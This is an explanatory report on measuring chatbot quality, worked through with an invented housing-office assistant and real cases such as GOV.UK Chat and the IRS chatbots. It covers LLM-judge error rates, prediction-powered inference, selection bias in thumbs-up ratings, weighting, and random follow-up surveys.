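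The judge's instructions contain the question, any earlier messages, the chatbot's reply, the rubric and a few graded examples. Asking about one fault at a time, and requiring a short reason before each verdict, helps a person see where the judge went wrong. A judge given only the passages the chatbot retrieved can check whether they support the answer, but it will approve a faithful summary of an outdated page. To check the facts, it needs the current rule or a correct answer written by an expert. Without either, it relies on what it learned in training, which is unlikely to include details such as a particular housing office's appeal deadline.

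The 400 graded answers are a ready-made test for a judge, provided that nobody used them to write its instructions. In the invented case, the result might be:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officers: correct** | 306 | 6 | 312 |
| **Officers: not correct** | 22 | 66 | 88 |
| **Total** | 328 | 72 | 400 |

The judge agrees with the officers on 372 answers, or 93%. Its sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it passes, is 98%, but its specificity, the share of bad answers that it catches, is only 75%. A developer who relied on the judge would therefore miss a quarter of the bad answers and estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 82% instead of 78%.

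Whether a judge overrates or underrates a chatbot depends on the chatbot's accuracy as well as the judge's own errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overrate a poor system and underrate a good one. The less accurate the system, the more wrong answers the judge can pass by mistake and the fewer correct answers it can reject. By the paper's formula, the housing office's judge would overrate any chatbot that is less than about 93% accurate.

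The judge's score would also understate improvements. With these error rates, each one-point rise in true accuracy adds only 0.73 points to the score, so a ten-point gain would appear as about seven. A new version of the chatbot may also change the judge's error rates, for example by making mistakes in more fluent language. The office would then need fresh human grades to tell whether a higher score reflected better answers.

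#### How often real judges are wrong

Measured error rates can be much higher than those in the invented case. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.2, predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. They tested the models on between 414 and 494 real votes for each of three pairs of chatbots. When GPT-5.2 compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, it identified 64% of Claude's wins and 50% of its losses, which is only slightly better than guessing.

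Chen and colleagues then used the judges' uncorrected verdicts to calculate ranges that should have contained the true result 90% of the time. The large number of machine grades made the ranges narrow, but in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the range never contained the true result in 1,000 random splits of the data.

Those judges were predicting people's preferences, which have no correct answer to look up. Checking a deadline against a published rule should be easier, and there is some evidence that a judge's usefulness depends on the task. Lee and colleagues examined when corrected machine grades are more precise than the same number of human grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on a similar set of preference votes was good enough to provide that gain, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot replies, the much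 weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) comes closer to factual question answering. It used judges to rank language models on three tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics problems). With correct labels for only 5% of the answers and a statistical correction, the rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ones on GPQA and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ranges calculated from the same labels and correction contained the true value in about 89% to 95% of cases on the three tests. Because these results are corrected, they don't show how often the judges were wrong. The office can't assume that any of these results apply to a housing chatbot, so it has to measure its own judge's accuracy.

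### Combining machine grades with human ones

A biased judge can still be useful if the office knows how large the bias is. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human grades to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's score on a much larger set:

corrected accuracy = judge's pass rate on the large set − (judge's pass rate on the human-graded set − human pass rate on the human-graded set)

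Suppose that the judge grades the 8,100 answers that the officers did not, and passes 82% of them. On the 400 that both graded, the judge passed 82% and the officers passed 78%, so the judge is four points too generous:

corrected accuracy = 82% − (82% − 78%) = 78%

If the judge had passed 84% of the 8,100, the corrected figure would have been 80%. This would suggest that the 400 happened to contain slightly more bad answers than the rest of the log.

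The advantage is a narrower range. Chen and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, from which the standard error follows:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m)

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the large set and n is the size of that set. On the human-graded set, m is the number of answers, d is the share on which the judge and the officers disagreed, and b is the judge's average error. With p = 0.82, n = 8,100, m = 400, d = 28/400 = 0.07 and b = 0.04, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 75.3% to 80.7%, compared with 73.7% to 81.8% from the officers' grades alone. Without a judge, the officers would have had to grade about 900 answers to get the same precision.

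More machine grades would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human ones. The judge's quality matters more. If it disagreed with the officers on more than about one answer in six, this formula would give a wider range than the human grades alone. A refined version, often called PPI++, avoids this by giving a weaker judge less weight. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, its ranges were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the basic method's. But on the real votes, the corrected ranges were still 27 to 30 points wide, because each correction used only 40 to 50 human labels.

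The method also works for steps before the answer, such as search. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to measure the share of relevant documents among the first few search results, and tests it in a live comparison of two systems. A team with a retrieval-augmented chatbot could use it to check whether a change to its search was worthwhile.

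#### When the human-graded answers are not typical

The correction is valid only if the human-graded answers are a random sample of the same log. Suppose the officers had graded answers that users had complained about, and only half of those answers were correct. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would pass about 62% of them, overstating their accuracy by nearly 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from 82% would put the chatbot's accuracy at about 70%, when it is 78%.

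Lee and colleagues recommend a different correction for such cases, based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The formula is the same as the one for correcting the count of questions in a category, with the judge's pass rate in place of the labelled share.

For the housing assistant, this is (0.82 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.75 − 1), or 78%, and the complaints would give the same result. This estimate is less precise than the one from prediction-powered inference. With the random sample of 400, its 95% range would be about 3.4 points either way, compared with 2.7. It also depends on the judge being equally good at spotting errors in both sets of answers, which may not be true if people complain mostly about complicated cases. A fresh random sample is safer than either correction, and the office can grade a small one each month.

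### Questions chosen by an outsider

People outside an organisation usually can't see its chatbot's log, so they test the chatbot with their own questions. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, with a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". The next day, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) described a test of 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder, a physician and medical correspondent for CBS News, found that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong.

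Even a random sample of 37 questions from the log would leave an uncertainty of up to about 15 percentage points either way. The more important limitation is that she chose the questions herself. A percentage from her test would describe only those 37 questions. It could not be used to estimate the accuracy of the answers users receive, because nobody outside the government knows how often users ask about the topics she tested.

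Some tests deliberately use subjects that attract misinformation. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put 50 questions on such subjects to five chatbots in February 2025. Two experts rated 49.6% of the responses problematic. Because of how the subjects were chosen, the result doesn't mean that half of all health answers were bad, even at the time. When a staff member at KFF, an American health policy organisation, asked three chatbots about 11 false health claims, KFF warned that the results reflected one user's experience and could not be generalised.

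Outsiders also tend to write clearer questions than users do. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes an experiment in which people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots. The chatbots did much worse in these live conversations, identifying the right condition only 34% of the time, partly because people left out important details. A sample from the log keeps such omissions, along with users' spelling mistakes and vague follow-ups.

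An expert's questions can expose dangerous errors on subjects too rare to turn up in a random sample. The housing office could ask a tenants' adviser to write 40 difficult questions. It could then put them to the assistant every month and report the results separately from the assistant's accuracy on the random sample.

An outside expert may also judge answers against evidence other than the sources the chatbot cites. America.gov's health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said on the day of the launch that AI could free people from "medical tyranny". If a page from one of those agencies were medically wrong, a grader who checked answers only against the agencies' pages would approve an answer that repeated the error. A physician can check the answer against the medical evidence.

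Any such test describes the chatbot only as it was on the day of the test. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering certain political questions. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers while others got refusals. An outside tester should therefore ask each question several times and keep the date and full text of every reply.

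## What ratings measure, and whose opinion they leave out

Housing officers graded 78% of the invented assistant's answers as correct, but only 44% of its ratings were thumbs-up. Both figures can be right, because the officers checked a random sample of answers against the office's rules, while the 306 ratings came from tenants who chose to click for their own reasons. To interpret those ratings, the office has to know what it asked tenants to judge and how those who responded differ from those who didn't.

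### Wording, scale and timing

Suppose a tenant asks whether she can end her tenancy early, and the assistant correctly tells her that she can't. If the office asks "Was this helpful?", she may say yes, because she now knows where she stands. If it asks "Are you satisfied?", she may say no, because she dislikes the rule. If it asks "Did this solve your problem?", she will probably say no, because she still has to pay rent on a flat she wants to leave. If the office shows a thumbs-up button with no question beside it, each user decides which of these questions to answer.

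Questions about whether a problem has been resolved are the hardest for users to answer. The IRS, the American tax agency, estimates how often one contact settles a matter partly from two survey items, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. They cover whether the taxpayer's needs were met and whether the taxpayer will now be able to avoid contacting the agency again. The second item requires a prediction, because a taxpayer can say whether the explanation sounded complete but may not find out for weeks whether another letter will arrive. An organisation that can match its survey replies to later calls can check how often these predictions are right.

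A satisfaction score can also change when the answers don't. It rose when GDS simulated replies faster than GOV.UK Chat's average of 10.7 seconds.

Which assistant users rate higher can depend on what they are asked to rate. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 45 medical specialists interpret genetic test results in three kinds of work, sometimes unaided, sometimes with the general-purpose chatbot DeepSeek and sometimes with ClinGeX, an assistant the researchers had built. The specialists then rated both assistants from 1 to 5 on confidence in the answers, willingness to use the assistant again, presentation, smoothness of operation and reliance on its output. ClinGeX had the higher average on nearly every item, but not on smoothness in two of the three kinds of work, so a hospital that asked only about smoothness could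 have chosen DeepSeek.

The scale affects the result too. Suppose 100 tenants rate the housing assistant from 1 to 5, and the counts from lowest to highest are 10, 10, 30, 30 and 20. The office could truthfully report an average of 3.4, or that 50% of tenants were satisfied (counting the 4s and 5s), or that only 20% were dissatisfied. If the only options were thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the 30 tenants who chose 3 would have to pick one or give no rating. Reports of a satisfaction rate should therefore give the question's wording, the scale and the scores that counted as satisfied.

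The placement and timing of a feedback question determine who sees it and what they know when they answer. A button under each reply reaches people before they have tried the advice. A survey at the end of a conversation misses anyone who leaves halfway. The IRS's chatbot for people who owe tax showed its survey only to users who finished without switching to a human, so it missed people who had switched because the chatbot hadn't helped. Officials also never read the survey's results. An email a week later reaches people who may know how things turned out, but the office needs their addresses, and some will have forgotten the conversation.

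An office can also choose whether to ask for ratings of single answers or of the whole conversation. A tenant who gets three useless replies and then a good one might give three thumbs-down and one thumbs-up, or 25% positive, but still rate the conversation a success. Ratings of single answers help developers find faults, while a rating of the conversation better reflects whether the tenant got what they came for. In a later part of their study, Zheng and colleagues asked for one feedback form per completed analysis, however many messages it had taken. This works for measuring time saved, but it can't show which message caused a problem. An office can collect both kinds of rating as long as it never adds them together.

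### GOV.UK Chat's survey of app users

The survey GDS ran after its app pilot had only 45 responses. Of the respondents, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it, which corresponds to 33 and 29 people.

The nine-point gap between the two questions is therefore a difference of four people. If all 45 answered both questions, at least four of them found the chatbot useful without being satisfied with it. Suppose exactly four did, and nobody was satisfied without finding it useful. If each of those four had been equally likely to give either of these mixed responses, all four would still have given the same one one time in eight. The survey is too small to establish that users in general are more likely to call the chatbot useful than to say they are satisfied with it.

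The percentages are imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula, are about 50% to 77% for satisfaction and 59% to 84% for usefulness.

Those intervals are valid only if the 45 respondents were a random sample of the pilot's users, which they almost certainly were not. Only 7% of the 641 users replied, and GDS doesn't say how many it invited or whether it sent reminders. Of those who replied, 29 were satisfied. Nobody knows what the 596 who didn't reply thought, so the satisfied share of all 641 could be anywhere from 4.5% to 97.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires evidence from outside the survey.

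The 641 were not typical of the public either. They got the chatbot through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unreleased apps, so they all had Apple devices and were willing to install test software. The ratings therefore don't include the opinions of people who struggle with technology or use Android phones.

GDS's earlier web pilot received 576 survey responses. Percentages from that survey would have a margin of error of about four points, compared with 13 or 14 points for the app survey. But the web pilot had 10,136 users, so even if every response came from a different person, fewer than 6% of users replied. The web survey therefore has much less sampling error than the app survey, but it is at least as vulnerable to selection bias, the error that arises when people who respond differ systematically from those who don't.

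### The taxpayers who found chatbots unhelpful

The reported result for the IRS is far worse, with 80% of taxpayers finding its chatbots unhelpful in the agency's own surveys. The figure comes from an article in MeriTalk, a government technology news site, about a report by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the official who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS. The article doesn't give the question, the number of replies or the response rate, or say which chatbots the surveys covered. At most, the figure describes 80% of the people who replied.

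The executive summary of the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) includes survey results on voicebots, which answer the telephone. Only about half of taxpayers found the voicebot for tracking refunds helpful, and 40% said the same of the one for amended returns. These results suggest that the IRS's automated services disappoint many of the people who answer surveys about them. They can't confirm the 80% figure, because a voicebot is a different product with different users.

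Such a percentage can reflect the opinions of a small share of users. In a planning document, *Automated Chatbot Interaction Survey*, the IRS asks for approval to survey users of eight chatbots, which handle about 4.8 million interactions a year. It would invite about 1.2 million users, chosen at random within each chatbot and season, and expects 30,848 replies, a response rate of 2.6%. MeriTalk doesn't link its figure to this survey, and the plan contains no results.

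The survey's design is good in several respects. It selects users at random, so it doesn't depend on who notices a button, and the agency intends to weight the replies so that each chatbot and season counts in proportion to its use. With so many replies, the agency expects quarterly margins of error between 1 and 4.5 percentage points for each chatbot.

However, those margins don't allow for differences between the 2.6% who reply and the 97.4% who don't. If half of the respondents were satisfied, the share among everyone invited could still be anything from about 1% to 99%. The IRS plans to adjust for non-response using usage patterns, the season and, where it has them, demographic details, but none of these shows whether the chatbot helped a particular person. It also plans to leave out incomplete sessions to make sure the survey reaches only genuine users, though some of those sessions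 will belong to people who gave up.

### How unequal response rates distort the score

A short formula shows how far the positive share of ratings can be from the share of satisfied users. Let q be the share of answers that satisfied the user, a the probability that a satisfied user rates an answer, and b the probability that a dissatisfied user does. Assume that people who click do so honestly. Out of every 100 answers, 100 × q × a get a thumbs-up and 100 × (1 − q) × b get a thumbs-down, so:

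positive share = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the positive share is q. In that case, a low response rate only reduces the sample size. If dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, the positive share is lower than q.

Suppose 80% of the housing assistant's 8,500 answers satisfied the tenant. If satisfied tenants rate 2% of their answers and dissatisfied tenants rate 10%, the 6,800 satisfactory answers receive 136 thumbs-up and the other 1,700 receive 170 thumbs-down. Those are the ratings in the office's log, and 44% of them are positive.

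The office sees only the 136 and the 170. To work backwards it needs the ratio of the two response rates, k = b/a:

q = 136k / (136k + 170)

| How likely dissatisfied tenants are to rate, compared with satisfied ones | Satisfied share | Satisfied tenants who rate | Dissatisfied tenants who rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 29% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Equally likely | 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 times | 62% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
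| 5 times | 80% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 times | 89% | 1.8% | 18.0% |

Every row fits the log exactly, and none of the response rates is absurd. Without assumptions about the tenants who didn't rate, the office knows only that at least 136 of the 8,500 answers satisfied the tenant and at least 170 did not, so the satisfied share is between 1.6% and 98.0%.

More ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct any bias in the estimate. The sampling error on 306 ratings is about six percentage points either way. A year of ratings at the same rate would reduce that to less than two points, but the estimate would stay at 44% even if the true share were 80%.

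Changes to the buttons can also change the score. Suppose the office makes them more prominent, so that satisfied tenants start rating 4% of the time, while dissatisfied tenants, who were already looking for a way to complain, stay at 10%. The number of thumbs-up would rise from 136 to 272, and the positive share from 44% to 62%. A manager might credit the developers with improving the chatbot, even though tenants' experience of it had not improved.

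If the buttons and the audience stay the same, the two response rates may stay roughly the same too. The score would still be wrong, but a fall in it would suggest that satisfaction had fallen. Tracking changes this way is the best use of raw ratings, though it assumes stable response rates, which can't be checked from the ratings alone.

### When satisfied users do more of the rating

Ratings sometimes overstate how satisfied users are, though people who run chatbots often assume that complaints are overrepresented. If the housing assistant's dissatisfied tenants were half as likely to rate as its satisfied ones, the true satisfied share would be 29%, compared with 44% in the log.

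Ratings can skew positive for several reasons. Dissatisfied users may leave before a survey appears, or see no point in giving feedback to a service that has just wasted their time. Satisfied users may click out of politeness. Regular users, who see the rating buttons most often, keep coming back because the chatbot suits them.

Reviews on shopping sites show a similar pattern. They tend to cluster at five stars, with a smaller group at one star and few in between. Buyers choose products they expect to like, which raises the scores, and people with lukewarm opinions seldom write reviews. The average score therefore doesn't reflect the typical buyer or the typical experience.

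Aurora, the Portuguese chatbot for parents, received an average rating of 4.37 out of 5 stars, although almost half of its replies to typed questions were error messages. The parents who got those messages may have rarely rated it, or they may have forgiven the errors because the menus, which most people used, worked well. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by recruiting people and getting a rating from every one of them, as Zheng and colleagues did with a questionnaire for their 45 specialists. The averages therefore include people who would never have clicked a button unprompted. In the two weeks after the trial, 29 of the 45 started new conversations with ClinGeX on their own. A survey of continuing users would have left out the other 16, who had less reason to praise it.

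The same study also collected less complete feedback. Over one month, 11 senior specialists used ClinGeX on tasks they chose themselves and filed a form after completing an analysis. They reported adopting the conclusion, fully or in part, in 91 of 96 cases (95%). A specialist who stopped using the assistant partway through a task because it wasn't helping may have had no completed analysis to report. The specialists averaged nearly nine forms each, so one or two enthusiasts could also have had a large effect on the adoption rate.

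In the controlled trial, by contrast, participants using ClinGeX reached a correct conclusion in 51% to 64% of cases, depending on the kind of work. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap between those figures and the 95%, because the trial's participants had less experience and worked on different cases, and a conclusion can be adopted without being correct. But anyone who saw only the 96 forms would have had no reason to expect such lower results in the trial.

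Even when everyone in a recruited group responds, their answers may differ from those of other users. These participants knew they were in a study, and they came from three medical centres where some of the developers worked. The questionnaire was anonymous, which should have made it easier to be candid, but colleagues may still have given kinder answers than strangers would. Similarly, a team that recruits tenants to test a housing chatbot can learn what every tester thinks, but will still have to ask how similar the testers are to tenants who didn't volunteer.

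### Weighting the ratings

Analysts often try to correct an unrepresentative set of ratings by weighting each group by its share of the log, as with the sample that held extra high-risk answers. The obvious way to group the ratings is by the subject of the question, because the log records the subject of every question, rated or not.

Suppose that the housing assistant's tenants rate answers about repairs much more often than other answers. The row in italics is the truth, which the office can't see:

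| | Repairs | Everything else | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,000 | 6,500 | 8,500 |
| *Satisfied tenants* | *1,200 (60%)* | *5,600 (86%)* | *6,800 (80%)* |
| Thumbs-up | 48 | 88 | 136 |
| Thumbs-down | 128 | 42 | 170 |
| Positive share of ratings | 27% | 68% | 44% |

Repairs account for 24% of the answers but 58% of the ratings, and they are also where the assistant does worst. Giving each subject its proper weight removes that distortion:

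weighted share = (2,000 × 27.3% + 6,500 × 67.7%) / 8,500 = 58%

Weighting by subject raises the estimate from 44% to 58%, still 22 points below the true 80%. Within each subject, dissatisfied tenants are still several times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. In repairs, 16% of dissatisfied tenants left a rating, compared with 4% of satisfied tenants. Weighting corrects how much the repairs ratings count overall, but those ratings still overrepresent dissatisfied tenants. It would remove the bias completely only if satisfied and dissatisfied tenants with the same kind of question were equally likely to rate.

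Weighting ratings by smaller groups may help if the groups separate people who differ in how readily they click a rating button. Weighting by subject, language and time of day might bring the average closer to the opinion of all users than weighting by subject alone. But no grouping based on facts in the log can correct the bias that arises when the quality of an answer itself affects whether people rate it.

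Inverse-probability weighting generalizes this idea. It weights each rating by one divided by the probability that the user would give it, so a rating from a group with a 2% response rate stands for 50 answers. If the office estimates those probabilities from the response rate in each subject (8.8% for repairs and 2% for everything else), the result is again 58%.

The method would be exact with the right probabilities. Each satisfied repairs tenant had a 4% chance of rating, and 48 did, so dividing 48 by 0.04 gives the true number, 1,200. But nobody can calculate the 4% without knowing how many satisfied tenants didn't rate, which is what the office wanted to find out.

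### A model that adds outside knowledge of response rates

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to overcome this problem with a statistical model. Both work at Cisco, a networking company. Their opening example is a chatbot whose user feedback suggested a quality of 34%, compared with 83% after a correction. The example comes from a disclosure Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% figure appears to be an estimate rather than the result of grading answers.

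Their software groups questions into topics with the embedding and clustering method used to find categories. For each topic, it counts the answers, the ratings and the positive ratings. The model then estimates the topic's share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

Two observed rates can't determine three unknowns. A topic with few thumbs-up may have bad answers, or it may have good answers and satisfied users who seldom click. Each of the five rows in the housing assistant's table is a different solution that fits the same counts.

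The model is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and narrows the range where the data allow. It is also hierarchical. Topics with few ratings borrow information from the others, so that a topic with three thumbs-down doesn't get an estimate of zero. In the version that worked best, Morandi and Viswanathan supplied informative priors for two of the three unknowns:

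- The response rate of satisfied users is around 7%, and probably between about 4% and 11%.
- Dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to respond, and probably between 1.4 and 4.6 times.

They deliberately gave the model no such hint about the quality of the answers.

#### The simulated test

To test the model on data in which the truth was known, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI-written responses that the language model GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 5,000 prompts with their 20,000 responses and counted a score of 7 or more as good, which made 62.5% of the responses good. Clustering produced 18 topics but left nearly half of the prompts ungrouped, and the researchers discarded those.

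The researchers then hid most of the scores and simulated users. For each topic, they set a response rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users, and multiplied it for dissatisfied users by a factor that also varied by topic. In the main test, this factor was between 1 and 10. About 17% of responses ended up with a rating, well above the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers describe as usual for working systems.

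| Method | Estimated share of good responses | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw positive share | 26% | 36 |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | 25 |
| Bayesian weighting by topic | 36% | 26 |
| One quality level and one pair of response rates overall | 37% | 25 |
| Quality by topic, one pair of response rates for all topics | 85% | 22 |
| Quality and response rates by topic, vague priors | 30% | 32 |
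| Quality and response rates by topic, informative priors | 55% | 8 |

Weighting by topic removed less than a third of the raw error, as expected from the housing example. Without outside information about who responds, the other models were still off by 22 to 32 points. The Bayesian weighting also understated the uncertainty, giving a 95% range of 33% to 40% when the true figure was 62.5%.

The model with informative priors gave a range of 38% to 72%, which contained the true value but is too wide for most decisions. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with different response rates. The model's range contained the true value every time and was typically 40 points wide. Its central estimate was usually within about five points of the true value, though it was too low in 45 of the 50 runs. The range from Bayesian weighting never contained the true value.

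They also varied the strength of the bias, by changing the highest multiplier that a topic could have:

| Highest multiplier for dissatisfied users | Raw error | Error with informative priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

The paper's abstract gives the lowest raw error as 25 points, but the detailed results show 2.5. The difference matters because the correction made the ratings less accurate in this case. Satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, so the raw ratings were already nearly right, and the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

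#### How far to trust the priors

The test gave the model an important advantage, because the simulated response rates for satisfied users averaged 7%, the value on which the researchers had centred the prior. An organisation with a real chatbot wouldn't know that number. The simulated users also never clicked the wrong button, and they counted as "satisfied" whenever GPT-4 had given a high score. The results therefore show that good information about response rates can correct a poor estimate, but not that an organisation will have it.

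For the housing assistant, the paper's two default values lead to opposite conclusions about the same log. If satisfied tenants rate 7% of the time, 136 thumbs-up imply 1,943 satisfactory answers, or 23% of the total. If dissatisfied tenants are instead 2.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the formula gives 67%. These defaults would also mislead a team whose satisfied users do more of the rating, because the second prior gives that possibility a probability of only about 6%.

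Morandi and Viswanathan accept that the defaults need adjusting and suggest using dashboard counts to do so. In their example, 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. An operator who assumes that half of users are satisfied can calculate that satisfied users respond 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%, so the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates is 2. They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. If between 30% and 70% of users were really satisfied, the ratio would be between 0.9 and 4.7, which they consider close enough.

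But putting those ratios back into the formula gives the same 30% and 70%. The ratio of 2 gives 50%, the operator's starting assumption, and a ratio calculated this way would do so whatever the counts were. For the housing assistant, the shortcut gives a ratio of 170 / 136 = 1.25, which again implies that 50% of tenants are satisfied. A wide prior makes the final range suitably vague, but the middle of that range still comes from the guess. The response rates have to come from a source other than the ratings they are meant to correct.

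The paper offers two checks. The first is to shift the priors within plausible limits and see whether the estimate changes much. If it does, the data contain too little information for any model. The second is to compare the estimate with people's judgments of quality in a small set of conversations. Users are the best judges of their own satisfaction, so the office needs to hear from some of those who didn't click.

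### Asking a random sample and pursuing those who don't reply

A small survey with persistent follow-up can reach people whose opinions are missing from thousands of voluntary ratings. Suppose the housing office picks 400 of the month's 8,500 answers at random and sends a one-question survey to the tenants who received them. It ignores the ratings and whether the tenant finished the conversation, so people who gave up are as likely to be invited as everyone else.

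Suppose that 160 of 400 invited tenants reply and 120 of them are satisfied. That is 75% of those who replied, but the share among all 400 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 240 were satisfied, to 90%, if all of them were. Inviting tenants at random gave a narrower range than the earlier 1.6% to 98.0% mainly because 40% of people replied instead of 3.6%. With the 2.6% response rate that the IRS expects, the range would have been about as wide as the earlier one.

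The office can't afford to chase all 240, so it picks 60 of them at random and telephones until it has spoken to as many as possible. It reaches 48, of whom 40 (83%) are satisfied. Those 48 stand for the whole silent group, which was 60% of the people invited:

satisfied share = 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 83.3% = 80%

Averaging all 208 replies would have produced 77%, because it gives too much weight to the tenants who replied at once. The gap is small here, but it grows as the replies of quick and reluctant respondents differ more.

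The 12 tenants whom the office never reached are 12% of those invited. Depending on what they thought, the estimate could be as low as 70% or as high as 82%. Sampling error adds roughly seven points either way. The estimate is still imprecise, but it is far better than any the 306 ratings could support. Obtaining it took 400 messages and 60 rounds of phone calls.

Telephone interviews can introduce their own bias, since tenants may be more polite to an officer than on a web form, especially if the officer works for their landlord. The office can reduce this bias by having someone outside the housing team make the calls and by asking the same question in the same words.

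If a chatbot's users are anonymous, the office can't contact them afterwards. It can instead show the question inside the chat to a random one in 20 users, and record who saw it and who ignored it. The office should have the software select these users when the conversation starts, because a prompt that appears only after a successful answer will inflate the chatbot's ratings. Some people will leave before seeing the question, and the office should count them as invited. Without that count it can't calculate a response rate, and readers can't judge how much selection bias could have affected the ratings.

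The survey also provides the number missing from the earlier formula. If 80% of tenants were satisfied and the log has 136 thumbs-up and 170 thumbs-down, dissatisfied tenants must have been five times as likely to rate. Given the uncertainty about the 12 who were never reached, the ratio could be from about 3 to 6, before allowing for sampling error. The office can use this ratio to correct the ratings in later months, or as the prior in a model like Morandi and Viswanathan's. It should repeat the survey whenever it changes the buttons or opens the chatbot to new users, since either could change who rates.

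## Why satisfied users may have received wrong answers

Suppose every tenant who used the invented housing assistant rated every answer honestly, and 80% of the answers satisfied them. The office would no longer have to worry that dissatisfied tenants are more willing to rate, but it still wouldn't know how many of the satisfying answers were false.

### Satisfaction and correctness in the same 100 answers

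Housing officers graded 78% of the invented assistant's answers as correct. Suppose a typical 100 answers divide by user satisfaction and correctness as follows. The wrong answers include five that the assistant should not have given because the question was out of scope.

| | Tenant satisfied | Tenant dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| **Wrong** | 10 | 12 | 22 |
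| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Ten of the 80 satisfied tenants received a wrong answer, and eight of the 20 complaints were about a correct answer.

Satisfying answers are correct more often than the others (88% against 40%), but satisfaction adds little as a test of correctness. If the office treated every satisfying answer as correct and every other answer as wrong, it would be right about 82 answers in 100. If it ignored the ratings and assumed all the answers were correct, it would be right about 78. Cohen's kappa between the tenants' verdicts and the officers' is 0.46.

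The ten wrong answers that satisfied tenants are the hardest to find because nobody reports them. Over the month, they account for 850 wrong answers, 45% of the total. A team that investigated only complaints would miss them even if every dissatisfied tenant complained, and few do. If 10% of dissatisfied tenants rate their answers, the office receives 170 thumbs-down in the month and can find about 102 of its 1,870 wrong answers by checking them. About 17 of the 136 thumbs-up are for wrong answers.

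The office can't tell from the two totals alone how many satisfied tenants received wrong answers. If 80 tenants in 100 are satisfied and 78 answers in 100 are correct, at least 2 satisfied tenants received a wrong answer. The number could be as high as 22 if every tenant who received a wrong answer was satisfied. To narrow that range, the office has to survey tenants and grade answers on the same sample. Grading the answers behind the 208 replies to its random survey would give the number per 100 to within about five either way.

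### Judging an answer without knowing the subject

A tenant who asks the chatbot for an appeal deadline does so because she doesn't know it. She can't check the date in the reply against her own knowledge, so she has to judge it by how the reply reads.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge whether a language model's answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others saw trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

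The main measure, called AUC, is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

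Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%, so their objections were no more reliable than the answers they rejected. These participants were mostly unfamiliar with the subjects and had nothing at stake. A tenant knows something about her own home and has a reason to read carefully, but she is probably no better able to recognise a wrong deadline.

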